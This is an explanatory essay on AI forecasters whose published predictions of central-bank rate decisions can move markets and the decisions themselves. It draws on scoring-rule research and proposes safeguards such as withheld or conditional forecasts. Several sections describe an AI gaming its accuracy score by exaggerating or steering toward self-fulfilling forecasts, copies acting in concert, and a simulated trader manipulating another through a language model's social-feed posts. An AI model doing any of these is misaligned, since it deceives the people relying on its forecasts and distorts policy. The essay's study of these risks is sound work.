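An AI that trades can influence market prices even if nobody reads its forecasts. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers' AI agents trade on Kalshi's events or use Kalshi's prices as a signal for the rest of their portfolios. If a prediction-market price were distorted, agents using it as a signal could spread the distortion to other markets.

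A Bloomberg analysis found that bots made up 5% of Polymarket's accounts but 75% of its trading volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. The analysis, which The Edge Singapore republished, identifies bots only by their trading patterns, so many may be simple programs that exploit price gaps without forecasting anything. The figures are also weak evidence about rate decisions, because sports drove most of the recent growth in prediction markets, as Radde (2026) showed in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*.

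To keep moving prices, an AI has to avoid losing its money. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports meeting a founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes such claims, but founders whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave general-purpose models real money in February and March. Over the same month, they lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could choose their own questions. Those models were older and weren't specially trained to forecast, so both accounts can be true.

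Even a successful AI on a prediction market might not move the number officials hear about, because arbitrage would pull the price back toward the one in the much larger futures market. For an AI to have much influence, futures traders would have to use it too.

### What do central banks do with AI?

Central banks mostly use AI to forecast the economy, not their own decisions. Since 2023 the Czech National Bank has compared a machine-learning model's forecasts with those of its economists, both made on the same day from the same data. The model's forecasts of quarterly GDP missed by 0.22 percentage points on average and the economists' by 0.21, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). The bank's governor expects the model to overtake the economists soon, though for now people still make the judgments.

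The Czech central bank tested how well OpenAI's language models and Grok could have forecast inflation a year ahead between 2019 and 2024. It concluded that they could not yet replace its usual methods, according to Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI’s limits as inflation forecasting tool*. A test on past years may overstate the models' accuracy, since their training data can include what happened.

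In *Deep-π*, Montes-Galdón (2026) of the European Central Bank used neural networks to estimate the persistent part of US inflation from 122 economic indicators. For early 2021, when professional forecasters expected inflation of 3% or less, one version's estimates pointed to a more lasting rise. These estimates were made years later, and the paper does not represent the ECB's views. An official who had seen such estimates in 2021 and believed them might have voted to raise rates sooner.

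Most central banks' economics departments now add AI or machine learning to their traditional models, according to Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*. But in an undated survey covered in finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*, more than 60% of central bank respondents said AI did not yet support their core operations. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, asks who is accountable for a judgment when AI has shaped the information behind it. A biased inflation forecast could change a rate decision, but only in the way that any bad economic data could, not because officials wanted to meet expectations.

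An AI that forecasts the market's reaction comes closer to that mechanism. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) had a language model simulate 30 traders, who read transcripts of ECB press conferences and forecast interest rates. The paper suggests that central banks could use such simulations to check a statement before releasing it. If a committee that disliked surprising markets used a simulation like this to compare raising rates with holding them, the AI's forecast could influence the vote without moving market prices.

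### How much influence would it take?

The model of a choice between no change and a quarter-point rise can illustrate the size of the effect. Take the closest possible decision, with a surprise weight α of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 4 basis points in the rise the economy needs. Suppose the market's number would be 50% without the AI. The AI forecasts a chance *q*, and its forecast has weight *w* in the number that officials see:

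market's number = (1 − *w*) × 50% + *w* × *q*

The actual chance of a rise is then

Φ(2.08 × *w* × (2*q* − 1))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below its mean plus z standard deviations. If *w* is 0.05 and the AI forecasts 100%, the market's number goes up to 52.5% and the chance of a rise to about 54%. Over 100 meetings as close as this one, the forecast would cause about four extra rises.

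The AI could not gain by making such an exaggerated forecast. Suppose it moves its forecast away from 50% by *d*, and the actual chance follows by *h*. Its expected squared error, the Brier score, becomes

0.25 + *d*² − 2*dh*

The error falls only if the actual chance moves more than half as far as the forecast, so that *h* is greater than *d*/2. For small moves, *h* is about 1.66*wd*, so moving the forecast away from 50% improves the Brier score once *w* passes about 0.3. A forecast other than 50% can be self-consistent only if the chance moves as far as the forecast does, which first happens when *w* is about 0.6.

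| AI's weight (*w*) | Forecast with the best expected score | Actual chance of a rise | Expected squared error | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 50% |
| 0.35 | 97% | 75% | 0.233 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 85% | 0.149 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 93% | 0.072 | 16%, 50%, 84% |
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 0.019 | 2%, 50%, 98% |

Because the decision is exactly balanced, low forecasts would score as well as high ones. With a weight of 0.35, for example, the AI would have the same expected score whether it forecast 3% or 97%.

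When the AI's forecast has a weight (*w*) between 0.3 and 0.6 in the market's number, the only honest forecast, meaning one that matches the probability it leads to, is 50%. But a confident forecast that is wrong by up to about 22 percentage points scores better. At higher weights there are several honest forecasts, but an exaggerated one still scores better. For example, if the AI's forecast is the market's number (*w* = 1), forecasting 100% gives an expected error of 0.019, compared with 0.023 for the honest forecast of 98%.

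These illustrations assume a central bank that cares a great deal about surprises. If α were 0.1, the best forecast would be 50% even for an AI whose forecast alone determined the market's. No single AI is likely to have anywhere near 30% of the weight in fed funds futures today.

### What do scoring rules reward when forecasts matter?

Proper scoring rules depend on the assumption that forecasts do not affect outcomes, which McCarthy stated as early as 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues worked out what happens when forecasts do affect outcomes. They count a forecast as honest if the forecaster believes it is self-consistent.

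They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only self-consistent forecast, and so the only honest one, does not earn the best score, even if the outcome responds only weakly to forecasts. If the way outcomes respond to forecasts varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is 0% or 100%.

The balanced example, where 50% stayed best until *w* reached 0.3, is an exception. With the Brier score, a small move away from exactly 50% has no first-order benefit. Suppose instead that the chance of a rise is 70% when the AI forecasts 70%, and that each point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.1 points. The AI then does best by forecasting 72.5%, which makes the true chance 70.25%. In this case, any influence, however small, rewards some exaggeration.

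But the exaggeration is small if the influence is small. Oesterheld and colleagues' results imply that under the Brier score, the best forecast on a yes-or-no question misses the true chance by at most the AI's influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example, this limit is 0.1 × 22.5, or 2.25 points, which equals the error. An AI with a weight of 0.05 in the rate example would never miss by more than about 4 points.

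The larger danger is that the AI may choose its forecast to bring about whichever outcome is easier to predict. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the probability of a run once readers had reacted. But the AI would get its best expected Brier score, which measures squared error, by forecasting a run with certainty. Under their formula, that forecast makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an expected squared error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest and far less harmful forecast of 10%.

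For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a developer who knows the limit of the AI's influence can design a scoring rule that keeps its forecasts as close to honest as desired. The rule has to penalize some errors vastly more than others. Suppose changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the event's probability by up to half a point, and the developer wants forecasts accurate to within one point. An exponential rule that achieves this penalizes a small misstatement about 4,000 times as heavily at 67% as at 50%, so an AI trained on it might never learn to forecast well near 50%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also constructed rules that discourage manipulation, in a model that includes audits.

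With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors, and a natural question about a rate decision has three (hold, rise by 25 basis points or rise by 50). A developer could ask separate yes-or-no questions, but then each forecast might affect the answers to the others.

An AI also has to discover that exaggerating lowers its expected error. In the 70% example, the expected squared error falls only from 0.2100 to 0.2095. To detect this difference from results alone, a developer would have to compare more than a million published forecasts of 70% with as many of 72.5%. It is easier for an AI to learn to exploit a stronger influence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated trader that controlled a language model posting on a social feed. Through reinforcement learning, the trader learned to manipulate another trader who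 followed the feed, and raised its profit by about 50%. A capable language model might also work out its influence by reasoning, without trial and error.

The training method can remove most of the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, an AI reaches a self-consistent forecast if each update treats the outcome as fixed and only moves the forecast closer to it. Training that compares several answers to one question has roughly this effect. But if there are several self-consistent forecasts, which one the AI reaches depends on where it started. In the rate example with *w* at 1, it would drift to 2% or 98%, just as the market price did.

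### What if many forecasters are copies of one AI?

One AI with a weight of 0.05 has little influence on the decision, but seven copies that give the same forecast have a combined weight of 0.35. If each copy took the others' forecasts as given, it would have no reason to move away from 50%, because its own influence is small. Oesterheld and colleagues find the same for prediction markets, where prices end up close to self-consistent if every trader is small. But a copy that expected the others to answer as it did might treat its choice as a choice for all seven, and it would then do best by forecasting 97%.

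There is good evidence that copies make mistakes together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) ran simulated markets with ten agents and found that all ten were right, or all ten wrong, much more often than independent agents would be. The agents were wrong 44% of the time, so if their errors had been independent, all ten would have been wrong on only about one question in 3,700. The paper expresses this as an effective number of forecasters, usually calculated as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

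However, *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that agents running on the same language model still made varied predictions in simulated asset markets. The survey of trading agents cites Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did, but also another study in which models copied analysts' ratings. Nobody has tested which tendency prevails in live markets.

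Agreement among AI agents can be useful. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices in a simulated market tracked an asset's true value more closely as the share of identical AI agents increased, as long as their information was accurate. A rate decision is different because a wrong forecast that the agents share can come partly true if the central bank follows the market.

Many AI forecasters may repeat the latest market price, which would slow the market's response to news rather than push it in a direction of their own. Suppose news moves other traders from 50% to 80%, while AIs that copy the price, with a combined weight of 0.3, still forecast 50%. The market price rises only to 71%, and then to 77% after the AIs copy the new price. The delay would matter most for news just before a meeting. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that herding strengthens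 the feedback from prices to traders' beliefs, which can make a large trader's manipulation more effective.

### What could developers do about rate questions?

The simplest precaution is to leave rate decisions out of training on live questions. A system that collects 500 questions a day would lose very little data by excluding eight Fed meetings a year. But the AI would get no practice with the Fed's new way of communicating unless its developers added the decisions later as past questions. It is also hard to decide which other questions to exclude, since mortgage rates, bond yields and bank shares all depend on expected policy. And an AI that had learned to exaggerate on other live questions might do the same if asked about the Fed.

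A developer can keep a forecast from influencing the decision by recording it before the meeting and releasing it afterwards, with proof of the date. This is probably the best choice if the forecast is only meant to train or test the AI, because the delay then has no drawback. But a withheld forecast is useless to anyone who wants to know what the Fed will do. Withholding it also fails if the developer or a customer trades on it, since the trades can move the market just as publication would.

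A developer who wants to publish most forecasts could reward the AI only for the unpublished ones. For example, the developer might withhold one forecast in ten at random, after the AI has made it, and score only the withheld forecasts, so that the AI would earn nothing by influencing the decision. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals of this kind, in which an AI predicts a world that its forecast cannot influence.

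The published forecasts would be slightly wrong, because they would describe what happens without publication. Suppose the economy needs a rise of 15 basis points on average and other investors put the chance of a rise at 50%. With α at 0.4 and the same standard deviation of 4, the chance of a rise is 73% if the AI publishes nothing, so it forecasts 73%. If the AI's weight is 0.2, publishing this raises the actual chance to 79%. Feedback would also be very slow, because at eight meetings a year the developer would score a Fed forecast about once every 15 months. Withholding a forecast would not remove its influence if another copy of the AI published the same one.

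The last remedy is to make the market price part of the question. The AI would give a separate chance of a rise for each of three cases, in which futures implied 25%, 50% or 75% on the eve of the meeting. In the rate example, the correct answers are 15%, 50% and 85% respectively. Readers could then see how strongly the committee seems to follow the market. After the meeting, the developer could apply an ordinary scoring rule to the answer for the price that occurred.

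Each meeting would test only one of the answers, so the AI could be careless about unlikely prices. Publishing the list could also affect which price occurs. The scoring would reward an AI that steered the market toward an extreme price, because its question would then be easier. The developer would therefore have to withhold the list as well or give up some of the protection.

The question's wording also makes it hard to isolate the price's influence, because when futures imply a high chance of a rise, the economy usually needs one. Developers would have to ask instead what the Fed would do if a fund had pushed the price up for reasons unrelated to the economy. That question is more useful to a central bank, but they could rarely score the answer, because such cases are uncommon and hard to identify.
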